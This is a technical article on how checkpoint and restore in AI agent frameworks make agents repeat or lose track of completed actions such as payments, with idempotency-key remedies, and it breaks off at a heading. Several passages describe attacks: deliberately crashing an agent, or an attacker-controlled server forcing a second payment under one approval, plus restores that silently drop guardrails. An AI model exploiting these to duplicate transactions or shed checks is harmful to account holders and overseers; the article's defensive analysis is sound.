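# Security risks of checkpoint and restore in AI agents that repeat tool calls

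## What a checkpoint saves and what a restore leaves unchanged

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and carries them out through tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program or an outside service, for example to read a file, run a command, send an email or transfer money. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the calls and keeps the agent's state. Many developers build the harness on a ready-made kit called an agent framework.

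The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns a tool call. The harness sends the call, waits for the result, adds it to the history and sends the longer history back to the model for the next decision. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another call. The model retains nothing of the run between decisions, so it knows about the agent's earlier actions only from the history it receives each time. If the entry for a payment is missing from that history, the model makes its next decision as though the payment had never happened.

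*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agent recovery, points out that restarting from scratch means repeating more work as a run accumulates state. Frameworks therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of some of the agent's state at one moment. Restoring a checkpoint means loading it and continuing from it. People call this rolling back when the checkpoint is earlier than the present state.

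Checkpoints are useful for more than recovering from crashes. An agent may propose a bank transfer on Friday evening and get its manager's approval on Monday, and with a checkpoint its process doesn't have to stay in memory all weekend. A programmer who dislikes the agent's approach may want to go back an hour and try a different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists error recovery, exploration of alternatives and human correction as the reasons LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Agent Development Kit let operators rewind. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the guide to this feature in the LangGraph framework, adds conversational memory, which keeps the earlier exchange available when a user sends a follow-up message.

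### Three kinds of checkpoint

Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and grouped them by what a rollback mainly restores. Some restore the framework's own records, others restore the files the agent works on, and a few restore the whole machine.

LangGraph saves framework state. A developer describes the agent as a graph whose nodes each do a piece of work, such as calling the model or a tool. LangGraph runs the graph in rounds called super-steps. In each round, it runs every node that is due, possibly in parallel, and then saves a checkpoint. In LangChain's example, a graph that runs node A and then node B leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input and A due next, one with A's output and B due next, and one with both outputs and no nodes left to run. Each checkpoint holds the accumulated values (typically messages and intermediate results), the names of the nodes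 due next and a pointer to the previous checkpoint.

On a restore, LangGraph skips the nodes before the checkpoint, because it already has their results, and runs the ones after it. It can start only at the boundary between two super-steps. If one of several parallel nodes fails, LangGraph keeps the output of those that finished and does not rerun them. But a node that makes two tool calls has no checkpoint between them. The snapshot does not include files that a node wrote to disk or programs it started.

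CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles, saves more of the surrounding configuration: inputs, agent memory, task progress, outputs and the history of events. By default it writes a checkpoint whenever a task finishes. Developers can have it save more often, up to once after every completed model call, but this creates many more files. A restore skips the completed tasks and runs the later ones using the saved outputs. CrewAI rebuilds the team from the checkpoint file, which cannot hold some code, including guardrails (checks on a task's output) that the developer wrote as functions. CrewAI warns about these guardrails when it writes the checkpoint. Guardrails written as text survive the restore, but those written as functions do not run afterward, so the restored team can do the same work with fewer checks.

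Coding agents mostly save workspace files. Cline, which runs inside a code editor, keeps a shadow Git repository separate from the project's own version history. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, it commits the current state of the project files there after each tool use, and the feature is on by default. The user can then restore only the files, cut back only the conversation, or do both. Cline recommends using checkpoints when letting the agent make edits and run commands without asking, because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That is fair for a bad edit, but restoring files does not undo a command that has emailed a customer.

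Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes a snapshot feature in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, that is off by default. When it is on, Hermes saves the project before it writes a file or runs a terminal command that it recognises as destructive, such as deleting or moving files, but at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. It skips files over 10 MB, directories with more than 50,000 files, and files that belong to a container. The rollback command restores the files and normally removes the latest turn of the conversation, so that the record and the files match. It skips any file whose contents differ from what Hermes last wrote with its file tools, on the assumption that the user has edited it. Read literally, that rule would also leave a file unrestored if the agent itself had changed it through a terminal command, unless the user asks for a full restore.

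Anthropic's file checkpointing for Claude has a narrower scope. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, written for developers who build on the Claude Agent SDK, it tracks only changes that the agent makes through three tools: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. It does not capture changes that the agent makes to the same files with shell commands, and Anthropic gives the same warning to users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Rewinding deletes files that the three tools created and returns files that they modified to their earlier content, but it leaves the conversation unchanged.

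The coding assistant Tabnine combines the two approaches described so far. It saves the project files, the conversation and the tool call that the agent was about to make, so that it can propose that call again after a restore.

The broadest checkpoints copy a whole sandbox, an isolated computer in which the agent works. E2B, which rents out such sandboxes in the cloud, saves both the file system and the memory, so a restore brings back running programs as well as files. The application has to request each snapshot. E2B then briefly pauses the sandbox, copies it and lets it continue. A restore starts a new sandbox from the copy and leaves the original as it is. One snapshot can start many sandboxes, each with the same half-finished work in memory. E2B also offers a lighter snapshot that saves only the disk. A new sandbox boots from that disk without the old one's running programs, memory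 or open connections.

### The recovery boundary

A larger snapshot closes some of these gaps but cannot close them all. To show why, Wu and colleagues treat an agent system as a set of components that change independently: the main agent, a subagent, the conversation record, a tool's running process and the workspace files. A checkpoint covers some of these components. The recovery boundary separates the state that a restore resets from the state it leaves unchanged. What they call the outside world, which includes payment services, mailboxes and remote databases, lies beyond the agent system altogether.

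Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at time *c* and restores it at a later time *r*. In simplified notation, the run then continues from

$$X = (S_c,\ U,\ W_r)$$

The restored run *X* combines the saved components *S* as they were at the checkpoint, the unsaved internal components *U* in whatever state the recovery leaves them, and the outside world *W* as it is at the time of the restore. The original formula indexes every component separately because even the saved ones may come from different points in the run. It leaves out messages in transit, except where a framework stores them as part of a component's state.

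The agent's files are the least predictable part of a restore. When a LangGraph agent crashes after editing files, the operator can restore its framework state from a checkpoint, but the files may not match that state. If the machine survived, the files are still there and may be newer than the checkpoint. If the agent was working in a temporary container that was lost in the crash, the new container may start with the files from its original template, which are older than the checkpoint. The operator may also rebuild the files from another source, such as a backup. In all these cases the checkpoint is intact, but the agent may continue from a combination of saved state and files that never existed during the original run.

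A sandbox snapshot can reduce *U* to nothing if every part of the agent system runs inside the sandbox, but it does not affect *W*. Suppose an agent has to pay an $80 invoice from an account holding $200. At 10:00 a snapshot copies everything on its machine, including a note that the balance is $200 and the invoice is unpaid. At 10:01 the agent sends the transfer, and the bank records it in its ledger and lowers the balance to $120. At 10:02 a fault stops the machine, and the operator restores the 10:00 snapshot. The note again gives a balance of $200 and an unpaid invoice, while the bank's ledger shows $120 and a completed payment. The agent may well pay the invoice a second time. A better snapshot of its machine would not help, because the ledger is on the bank's computers.

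The completed payment is an external effect, a lasting change outside the recovery boundary. Zheng and colleagues connect the difficulty to the output commit problem, which fault-tolerance researchers described decades before language-model agents existed. The problem is that a system that returns to an earlier state cannot take back what it has already sent out.

Whether a restore undoes an action depends on where the affected state is kept and which parts the restore covers, not on the kind of action. If the "bank" had been a test program inside the sandbox, its ledger would have gone back to 10:00 with everything else. On the coding platform Replit, checkpoints include project files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the contents of the connected database. Yet a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user ticks an extra option, and even then it restores only the development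 database. Restoring the production database, which real customers use, takes a separate procedure. This caution is reasonable, because rolling back a live database would also erase whatever other people had entered since the checkpoint. But it means that a list of what a checkpoint contains is not enough to determine what a rollback will reset.

### What triggers a restore

After a crash, recovery may run without anyone watching. In the scenario that Zheng and colleagues describe, the framework automatically returns to the last checkpoint as soon as the agent fails. Wu and colleagues also allow for restarts by a person or the hosting environment. Such a restore normally uses the latest checkpoint, and how recent that is depends on settings that few users will see. LangGraph's "exit" mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, its "async" mode saves while the next step is running, and its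 "sync" mode, in the Python version, finishes saving before the next step starts. In the JavaScript version, LangChain warns, steps can go ahead before "sync" writes are complete, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. If a new run in "exit" mode crashes midway, LangGraph has no record of the run, whatever calls the agent had already sent. CrewAI's automatic saves are also best-effort. If a write fails, CrewAI logs the failure and continues the run.

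A restore can happen without a failure. When a LangGraph agent reaches a point that requires human approval, the framework saves the state and waits indefinitely. The person's answer reloads the state and resumes the run. LangChain states that the whole node then starts again from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. Any code before the approval request therefore runs twice, so LangChain tells developers to put lasting changes after the request or make them safe to repeat. Other people may also change the outside world during the pause. After a long one, LangChain advises re-reading prices, stock levels and policies before the agent acts on them.

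A user can also rewind on purpose, to undo a mistake or try another path, and may choose a checkpoint from hours earlier, with many actions completed since. LangGraph offers this as "time travel" in two forms. What LangChain calls "replay" runs the later nodes again, with new model calls and new requests to outside services, which may return different results. This is more precisely called re-execution, because replay in the strict sense returns the recorded result of an earlier call without sending it again. LangChain's "fork" starts a new branch from an old checkpoint with altered state and keeps the original history. It also re-executes the later nodes, but only LangGraph's saved state is branched, so both branches act on the same external systems, such as a bank account. Zheng and colleagues report that Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns users that a rewind cannot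 undo effects on external systems.

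## How a restore makes an agent repeat a completed action

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $500 from a company account that holds $2,000. A manager has approved the invoice, and the harness has saved a checkpoint with the payment as the next step. The agent sends the transfer. The bank commits it, entering it permanently in its ledger, and returns a confirmation. Before the harness can save the confirmation, the machine runs out of memory and the agent's process crashes. The framework starts a new process, loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. This crash is accidental, but an attacker can cause one on purpose.

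| Moment | Agent's record | Bank's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $500 still to pay | No payment, balance $2,000 |
| After the payment, just before the crash | Confirmation in memory only; the checkpoint still shows $500 to pay | One payment of $500, balance $1,500 |
| After the restore | $500 still to pay | One payment of $500, balance $1,500 |
| After the second payment | One payment of $500, nothing left to pay | Two payments of $500, balance $1,000 |

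After the restore, the agent's record is the same as it was before the payment, so paying the invoice still appears to be the correct next step. If the checkpoint already contains the tool call that the model chose, the harness sends it again without running the model. If the checkpoint is older than that choice, the model has to decide again and may write the request differently, which can prevent a bank from detecting the duplicate.

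After the second payment goes through, the agent's history contains only one approval, one payment and one confirmation. A reviewer would have to compare it with the bank's ledger to find the duplicate payment.

The agent could also send the payment more than twice. If a bug in the code that reads the bank's confirmation caused the crash, the new process would crash at the same point. Automatic recovery could then send another $500 on every restart until it reached a retry limit, somebody stopped it or the account ran out of money.

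Wu and colleagues call this failure an unrecorded external effect. They call the second payment "effect replay", although it is re-execution rather than replay in the strict sense.

### The output commit problem

The output commit problem comes from research on groups of programs that exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews methods for recovering such groups after a failure. Its examples of the outside world are a printer, which cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has handed to a customer. The survey models the outside world as a single process that never fails, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back.

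Programs inside such a system can roll back together. Suppose one program sends a message to another, crashes and returns to a state from before it sent the message. The receiver now has a message that, according to the sender's restored state, was never sent. That combination could not occur without a failure, so the recovery method also rolls the receiver back to a point before the message arrived. In the $500 example, the bank is the receiver. Rolling back its ledger would make the two records agree again, but a bank won't do that when a customer's computer runs out of memory.

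Since the system cannot withdraw an output, before sending one it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends it, whatever fails afterward. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and trace it to work that Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini published in 1985. For example, if a cash machine pays out before the withdrawal request is saved to durable storage and the system then crashes, the customer has the money but the restored system has no record of the request.

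Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes one way to meet the requirement. Programs in their system may process a message before the system has logged it to storage that survives a crash. This saves time, but a result can then depend on a message that a crash would erase. Each message therefore carries a list of what it depends on, including messages that other programs received. A component at the edge of the system normally holds back output to an external device until the logs cover everything on that list.

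In the patent's example, a program produces a message for a printer. The program has logged the input that led to the message, but that input came from another program and depended on something the other program had not yet logged. The system therefore delays sending the message to the printer. If the other program crashes before logging it, the system can discard the message, because nothing has been printed. The patent allows an exception for receivers, such as databases, that can begin work on an unconfirmed request and wait for a final signal to complete or abandon it.

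The agent framework LangGraph has an "async" mode that saves one step while the next is already running, so the agent may send a payment before the approval for it is saved to disk. If the agent crashes at that moment, a restore could return it to a state in which nobody has approved the invoice, although the bank has already paid it.

Following the rule is not enough to prevent the duplicate. In the $500 example, the harness saved the approval and the pending payment before the agent sent anything, so the state behind the output was recoverable. The agent resumed from that state and reached the instruction to pay again. Strom and Yemini numbered the messages inside their system so that a receiver could recognize and discard duplicates. This works only if the receiver keeps track of the numbers. Outside services can use a similar method with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service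 recognize a repeated request.

Elnozahy and colleagues also distinguish between recovery that uses only checkpoints and recovery that adds a log. The log records every event that the program could not have predicted, such as an incoming message. After a crash, the system replays these events in their original order, and the program repeats its earlier behavior exactly if it is otherwise deterministic. Checkpoints alone do not guarantee this, and Elnozahy and colleagues judge that approach "ill suited" to programs that interact frequently with the outside world. A checkpointed agent fits that description, since it may contact an outside service at almost every turn.

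Strict logging slows the program, which must wait for each event to reach durable storage before anyone outside can see its effects. Even then, the bank commits the payment before the program can receive and log the confirmation. If the program crashes between those two steps, the payment is in the bank's ledger but the confirmation is missing from the log.

### Three delivery guarantees

Engineers use three terms to describe how many times an action can take effect when a system might repeat it. An at-least-once system retries an action until it receives confirmation, so the action may happen more than once. An at-most-once system never retries an action that may already have happened, so the action may not happen at all. An exactly-once system produces the required effect once. For the $500 invoice, an at-least-once system may pay $1,000 or more, an at-most-once system may pay nothing,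 and an exactly-once system pays $500.

At-least-once is a sensible default for many operations. Reading a bank balance twice or setting a customer's address to the same value twice does no harm, because these operations are idempotent, meaning they have the same effect however often they run. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses at-least-once as the default in its toolkit for programs that must survive interruptions. After any interruption, the toolkit runs the unfinished step again, and AWS warns that the step's code must tolerate this. AWS recommends at-most-once for charging a payment card or sending a one-off text message. Developers who want no more than one attempt overall must also turn off retries.

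An at-most-once system will not send a payment again after a crash, but the people who run the agent may not know whether it sent the payment the first time, so someone has to check the bank account. That is probably better than paying a $500 invoice twice, but if the action is sending an urgent alert to a hospital, a missing message would be much more serious than a duplicate.

An exactly-once guarantee means that an action takes effect once, however many times the code runs. An agent may send a payment request twice and still pay once if the bank recognizes the repeated request and returns its earlier answer. The agent's software cannot provide this guarantee on its own. Diagrid sells more elaborate recovery software that resumes a workflow after a failure, but its *What are the limitations of durable execution for AI agent side effects?* tells customers that the software does not guarantee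 exactly-once effects on outside systems. Customers have to add idempotency keys or reconciliation, which means comparing their own records with those of the outside service. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and found none that enforced exactly-once where the agent calls its tools.

### Why a whole step runs again

An agent can repeat a completed action even if its process never dies. Suppose a LangGraph node submits the $500 payment and then fetches a receipt from another server. The payment succeeds, but the receipt server is down for maintenance and the node fails. Because LangGraph saves only between steps, its latest checkpoint dates from before the payment, and the resumed node submits the payment again. Wu and colleagues built such a workflow, with an attacker controlling the receipt server, and obtained a second payment under a single approval.

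LangGraph repeats the successful call because its checkpoint does not record how far the code inside a node had run, so it reruns a node that failed on its last line as if it had never started. Van Dongen, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, a restart from the checkpoint runs all three operations. She was writing for Restate, which sells a competing approach that records each operation separately, but her description agrees with how LangGraph's makers explain their product.

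A restore can repeat more actions when a single step contains more of them. If one node pays ten suppliers in a loop and crashes after the seventh payment, the restored node will pay those seven again before it reaches the eighth. A developer can give each payment its own node and have LangGraph finish every save before it starts the next step. Restoring after a crash would then normally repeat at most one payment, but LangGraph would write to storage more often.

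LangChain advises developers to put lasting changes and unpredictable operations inside tasks, which are smaller units of work whose results LangGraph can save, and to make the workflow idempotent. Both are necessary. A task shortens the interval in which a crash can cause a duplicate but doesn't eliminate it, because the bank commits the payment before LangGraph can save the task's result.

### Changing the order of acting and saving

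Saving before paying prevents the duplicate payment, but it can cause the payment to be skipped. Suppose the harness records the invoice as paid and then sends the $500. If the process crashes after the payment, the restored agent finds the invoice marked as paid and doesn't pay it again. But if the process crashes between the save and the payment, the restored agent finds the same mark, and the supplier never gets the money. A skipped payment may also be harder to notice than a duplicate because it leaves no line in the bank's ledger, and the company may learn of it only when the supplier complains.

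Programming the agent more carefully won't solve this on its own. Under either order, the restored record is the same whether the crash came just before the payment or just after it, so any rule that uses only this record must make the agent do the same thing in both cases. If the agent pays after the restore, it pays twice when the first payment had already gone through, and if it doesn't pay, the supplier gets nothing when the payment had not gone through.

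A third kind of record, "payment started, outcome unknown", would be more accurate. It would give the restored agent a reason to stop and check, though the agent would still need information from the bank. The gap would disappear if a single operation could update both the bank's ledger and the agent's checkpoint. A database transaction can do this when both records are in the same database, but the ledger and the checkpoint are normally stored separately.

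Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, each of which made a lasting change outside the agent. They modeled the actions on patterns in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for testing agents. They built two equivalent versions of each workflow, one that acted and then saved its progress and one that saved and then acted. They injected a recoverable failure between the action and the save, then resumed the run from its latest checkpoint with the framework's own recovery mechanism. They counted the resumed run as a failure if it repeated an effect that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

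| External action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or updating a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

These percentages apply when a crash falls in this gap, as it did in every run. Most real crashes will come at other times, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in use. If, hypothetically, a crash in the gap hit one payment in 100,000, a failure rate of 93.8% would mean just under one duplicate per 100,000 payments. Estimating the real rate would require data on how often crashes fall in the gap, which depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliable the surrounding services are. A node that waits several minutes for a receipt is exposed for much longer than one that saves its result immediately.

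The experiment shows that an agent rarely recovers when the crash comes at the wrong moment. The result hardly varies between payments, messages and changes to resources. The gap between 90 and 93 failures is not a good reason to prefer acting first, because it is only three workflows and the two errors do different kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues do not explain why a few runs avoided failure. An agent that checked the outside service before acting might have noticed the problem, but they do not report whether this happened.

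### Effects that the agent loses track of

Losing the record of an action can make a restored agent repeat it, and also leaves the agent without what it needs to manage the effects of that action. Wu and colleagues call this an orphaned effect. Their example is an agent that replaces a cloud credential, a secret key that gives a program access to a cloud account. The agent has to request a new key, record its identifier and then revoke the old key.

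The cloud service creates the new key, *k*₁, but the agent fails before it records the identifier. After the restore, the agent requests a key again and receives a different one, *k*₂, which it records and manages from then on. The replacement appears to have succeeded, but *k*₁ is still active, and nobody knows to revoke it because the agent has no record of it. If *k*₁ leaked, for instance through a file that the crashed process left behind, whoever found it could have access for as long as the key stayed valid.

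A restore can leave a completed action untracked even if the agent never repeats it. Suppose the manager cancels the $500 invoice just after the restore. The bank has already sent the money, but the agent's record shows no payment, so the agent closes the task without asking for a refund. The transaction number that would help trace the payment was lost when the process crashed. A guard against duplicate requests would not help, because the agent never makes a second one.

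An administrator can find such an effect only by starting with the outside service's records, for example by listing every active key in the cloud account and comparing the list with the keys the agent has recorded. This works only if the service offers such a list, and nothing in the restored agent's own state indicates that a check is needed.

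## Why duplicate detection can miss the repeated request

A bank can refuse the second $500 payment if it recognizes the request as a repeat. It can't rely on the amount and recipient alone, because a company may owe the same supplier $500 twice. Many payment services therefore let the sender attach an idempotency key, which the sender reuses when repeating a request and changes when making a new one. This works for an ordinary program that loses its connection and tries again. But a restored agent may have lost the key it used the first time, or may send different details under the original key.

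### How a service handles an idempotency key

Suppose the sender labels the $500 payment with the key K-81 (real keys are usually long random strings). Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how version 1 of the payment company's programming interface handles such keys. When Stripe first receives K-81, it makes the payment and saves its response with the key. If K-81 arrives again with the same amount, recipient and other details, Stripe returns the saved response and does not pay again. If K-81 arrives with a different amount, Stripe returns an error to guard against accidental reuse of the key. Stripe may delete the key once it is at least 24 hours old, and a request with K-81 after the deletion counts as a new payment.

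The saved response can be an error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that an operation may have taken effect even though the server reported an internal error, and that repeating the request with the same key only returns the same error. Developers should check what happened before trying a new key. They should also keep the old key if Stripe reports that the first request is still running, since a new key could start a second payment. Version 2 of the API has a 30-day window for detecting duplicates, and when a client repeats a failed request, Stripe tries to complete the unfinished work.

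The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common version of the idempotency key for web services. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) specifies where the key goes in a request and how a server should respond to it. The text, dated 22 October 2026, is the eighth numbered revision of an active draft, not a finished standard. A server that follows it may compute a fingerprint of each request, such as a checksum of all its content or of selected fields. The server should return one kind of error if a known key arrives with different content and another if a retry arrives while the original request is still running. Each service sets its own time limit for keys and should publish it. Without such documentation, a client cannot assume that a server processes the key at all.

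In the previous version of the draft, Jena and Dalal (2025) wrote that a server should answer a repeat of a completed request with the earlier result, whether success or error. The current version instead calls for a response consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended, which seems to allow Stripe's newer practice of finishing failed work.

Some services have much shorter time limits. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing software company Chargebee, gives a limit of 30 minutes, and the payment company Nuvei keeps a saved response for 15 minutes. These limits are long enough for a program that retries within seconds, but a user may rewind an agent hours or days later. If the agent paid on Friday evening and a user restores Friday's checkpoint on Monday, the agent may send the correct key after the service has deleted it.

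Stripe tells developers to stop retrying a request 24 hours after they first sent it and instead find out what happened. A restored agent may not know when it first sent a request, but a request sent after the checkpoint can't be older than the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is less than 24 hours old when the agent repeats the payment, Stripe should still have the idempotency key.

### Why a restored model may write a different request

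When the checkpoint is older than the tool call, the model has to write the request again, and the wording, the parameters or the key may differ.

A language model writes a request in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the software around it converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

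The software then samples the next token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. The temperature *τ* controls how much the choice varies. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0, the software always takes that token, so identical input should produce identical output.

In practice, small numerical differences can still change the output. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to rounding in calculations on graphics processors, citing earlier studies but no measurements of their own. Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from very long sums, and the order of the additions may depend on how many other requests the server is processing.

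Such a tiny difference matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. Once the software picks a different token, the rest of the text may change too, because the model generates each later token from the ones before it. The amount is unlikely to change if the invoice plainly states $500. The payment's description is more likely to vary, for example from "Invoice 1042" on one run to "Payment for invoice 1042" on the next. An invented reference number is probably the least stable part, since no digit in it scores much higher than another.

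Developers can remove the numerical variation with inference software that performs the additions in a fixed order. The output is then reproducible only if the model, its settings and its entire input are also the same, and after a restore they may not be. The harness may add the current time or a note about the crash to the input. If the agent checks the company's account again, the bank reports $1,500 instead of $2,000. A provider may have updated the model between the two runs. And if the agent gets its reference number from a tool that generates random identifiers, it will receive a new one even if the model behaves the same way.

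### Ten payments to a simulated bank

Zheng and colleagues tested whether such a change is enough to get a second payment past a bank. They ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and simulated the outside services, including a bank that used a unique reference ID to detect duplicate transfers. They saved a checkpoint after the agent had verified the payment but before it sent the transfer, and later restored that checkpoint with Claude Code's rewind feature. The bank recorded a duplicate transfer in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

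Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 100% for 10 out of 10, and 0% to about 31% for 0 out of 10. These intervals do not overlap, so the restore clearly made a difference in this setup. The result covers only one model, one agent and one simulated bank.

The choice of reference ID matters more than the number of runs. The model generated the ID after the checkpoint, so the restored agent had no copy of the old one. Any program that generated a random reference at that point would have failed in the same way, even if it had otherwise behaved identically. The experiment therefore shows that duplicate detection fails when the restore erases the ID, but it is much weaker evidence that changes in a model's wording cause the same failure. To test that, Zheng and colleagues would have needed runs in which the harness supplied the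 same ID both times and only the rest of the request could vary.

They argue that existing protections fail because they assume a caller will send an identical request when it retries, whereas an agent "inevitably" sends a different one. "Inevitably" is too strong for this evidence, because a harness that saved the tool call before sending it could repeat it exactly. But their account fits the common case where a developer lets the model fill in every field, including the one meant to identify the payment.

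### Where to generate the key

Whether the bank detects the repeated $500 payment depends on who creates the key and when. In the following comparison, the agent is paying invoice 1042, the bank still has the first key, and the rest of the request is the same after the restore.

| Source of the key | Key before the crash | Key after the restore | Bank's response | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
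| The model makes it up after the checkpoint | 7f3a | c21e | Makes a new payment | $1,000 |
| The harness creates it and saves it in the checkpoint before the call | 7f3a | 7f3a | Returns the first result | $500 |
| The harness derives it from the invoice number | inv-1042 | inv-1042 | Returns the first result | $500 |

Stripe's software libraries can generate idempotency keys for their own retries, but if an application may retry after a process restart, Stripe recommends that the developer create a key, store it and send it with every attempt. For an agent, the harness should attach the stored key, because a model that has to copy the key into each request might replace it.

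A saved key helps only if the restore loads a checkpoint that contains it. Suppose the harness creates the key and saves it in a checkpoint at noon, and the agent pays at 12:01. If the machine crashes at 12:02, the latest checkpoint has the key and the bank can recognize the repeat. If a user rewinds the agent to a checkpoint from 11:00, the key is gone, so the harness creates a new one when the agent reaches the invoice again, and the bank pays twice. Keeping the key in a separate record that the restore does not erase would prevent the second payment, provided the harness can tell which key belongs to which payment.

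The saved key can also reach the bank with changed details. If the bank compares every field and the model has reworded the description, the bank returns an error. The company has not paid twice, but the agent must now handle an error on a payment it has no record of attempting before. It might conclude that the key is faulty and ask for a new one. Stripe advises first confirming that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running. A harness can avoid the mismatch by saving the whole request with the key. Alternatively, the service could compare only the fields that matter, such as the amount and the recipient, as the IETF draft permits.

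If the harness derives the key from the invoice, it can compute the same key again after a rewind to any checkpoint. Stripe lists deriving keys this way as a common method and gives a shopping cart's ID as an example. The harness has to take the number from the invoice record, because a model might write "1042" on one run and "INV-1042" on another.

But a derived key can block an intended second payment. Suppose invoice 1042 is for $1,000, payable in two installments of $500, and the agent pays both on the same day. The second request has the same key and parameters as the first, so the bank returns the first confirmation. The agent records both installments as paid, but the supplier receives only $500. If the installments had been $600 and $400, the different amounts would at least have caused an error. The same problem can occur when a supplier's bank returns a payment and the company tries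 again.

The remedy is to derive the key from the particular payment the company owes, for example "inv-1042-installment-2". A replacement for a returned payment also needs its own number, ideally one assigned by a person or an accounting system. Counting attempts would not work, because the key would change with every retry and the bank would accept each retry as a new payment.

Some systems compute the key from the content of the request instead. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools in which each tool's designer chooses the fields that make up the key. If the same key comes up again within 24 hours, the system returns the stored result. Pan and Hou say this eliminates a class of data corruption by agents, but they did not test it with a restore, and their comparison of 50 tasks did not measure duplicates. The system can miss a repeated request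 if the key includes a free-text description, because rewording the description changes the key. It can also mistake a new request for a repeat if the key includes only the recipient and the amount, as when someone owes the same recipient two separate debts of $500.

arpitbhayani.me's *Designing Idempotent API Endpoints for Payments*, an engineering article, raises both objections to checksums of a whole request. Even a change in spacing produces a different checksum, while two intended transfers of $100 to the same person within a minute produce the same one. The article concludes that the sender has to state explicitly whether it means to repeat a payment or make another.

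Predictable keys are also a security risk. Invoice numbers often run in sequence, so an outsider may be able to guess them. Jena and colleagues warn that on a poorly designed service, an attacker could use guessed keys to retrieve saved responses that belong to other customers. They recommend random keys and advise services to combine each key with information about the client that only the service knows. A harness can generate a random key and still reuse it after a restore if it stores the key next to the invoice number, in a record that survives the restore.

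### When the agent remembers its first attempt

An agent can also cause a duplicate when it knows it has already tried. If the connection times out after it sends a request, it has to decide whether to send the request again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this situation in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. In each episode, the agent carried out a task, such as charging several customers and notifying the finance department, while LIMBO recorded every action that took effect.

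Li introduced 12 kinds of fault. In four of them the service plainly refuses the request, because it is temporarily unavailable, suffers a longer outage, receives too many requests or has renamed a field. In two, the agent gets a timeout or a server error and the service never carried out the request. Another interrupts a batch halfway through. The remaining five leave a completed or pending action that the agent can easily duplicate. For four of these, Li reports the following duplicate rates for the six frontier models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

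| Fault | What the agent sees | What the service does | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | Timeout | Carries out the request, but the response goes missing | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Server error | Carries out the request | 8% |
| Late execution | Timeout | Carries out the request 90 seconds after the agent sends it | 56% |
| Double delivery | Success | Receives the request twice and carries out both | 74% |

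The fifth is another form of late execution, with a delay of anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours.

The frontier models handled lost confirmations well because they usually checked the service's records before trying again. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, caused a duplicate in 18% of episodes with a lost confirmation and 47% of episodes with a misleading error. Despite their caution, the agents completed the task 99% of the time when the service had never carried out the request.

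Checking the records before repeating a request could also fail when the original request executed late. The agent found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original took effect too. In 297 episodes an agent repeated the request within a minute, and 69% of these ended with a duplicate. In another 123 the agent waited at least a minute before repeating it, and all of these ended with a duplicate. Almost all of the agents that waited were using a service whose records lag behind its actions, and they allowed for that lag but not for the late execution as well. For example, an email that leaves after 90 seconds can take another 120 seconds to appear in the simulated Sent folder, so an agent that looks after two minutes finds nothing there. Agents that never repeated the request caused a duplicate in only 1% of 84 episodes.

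Double delivery is even harder to catch because the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. The rate was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models, so better judgment made no visible difference, and only a key on the original request can help.

Frontier models duplicated 13% of requests when they had no records to check, compared with 28% when records were up to date and 31% when records lagged. Without records, they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of episodes. The operator had access to the true outcome and always reported it correctly, which most companies could not guarantee.

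These rates come from agents explicitly told to do everything exactly once. Li removed that instruction for six models and reran the same episodes. The duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late execution. It barely changed for double delivery. Agents in everyday use rarely get such an instruction, so they may do worse.

### Why checking is not enough and a stable key is

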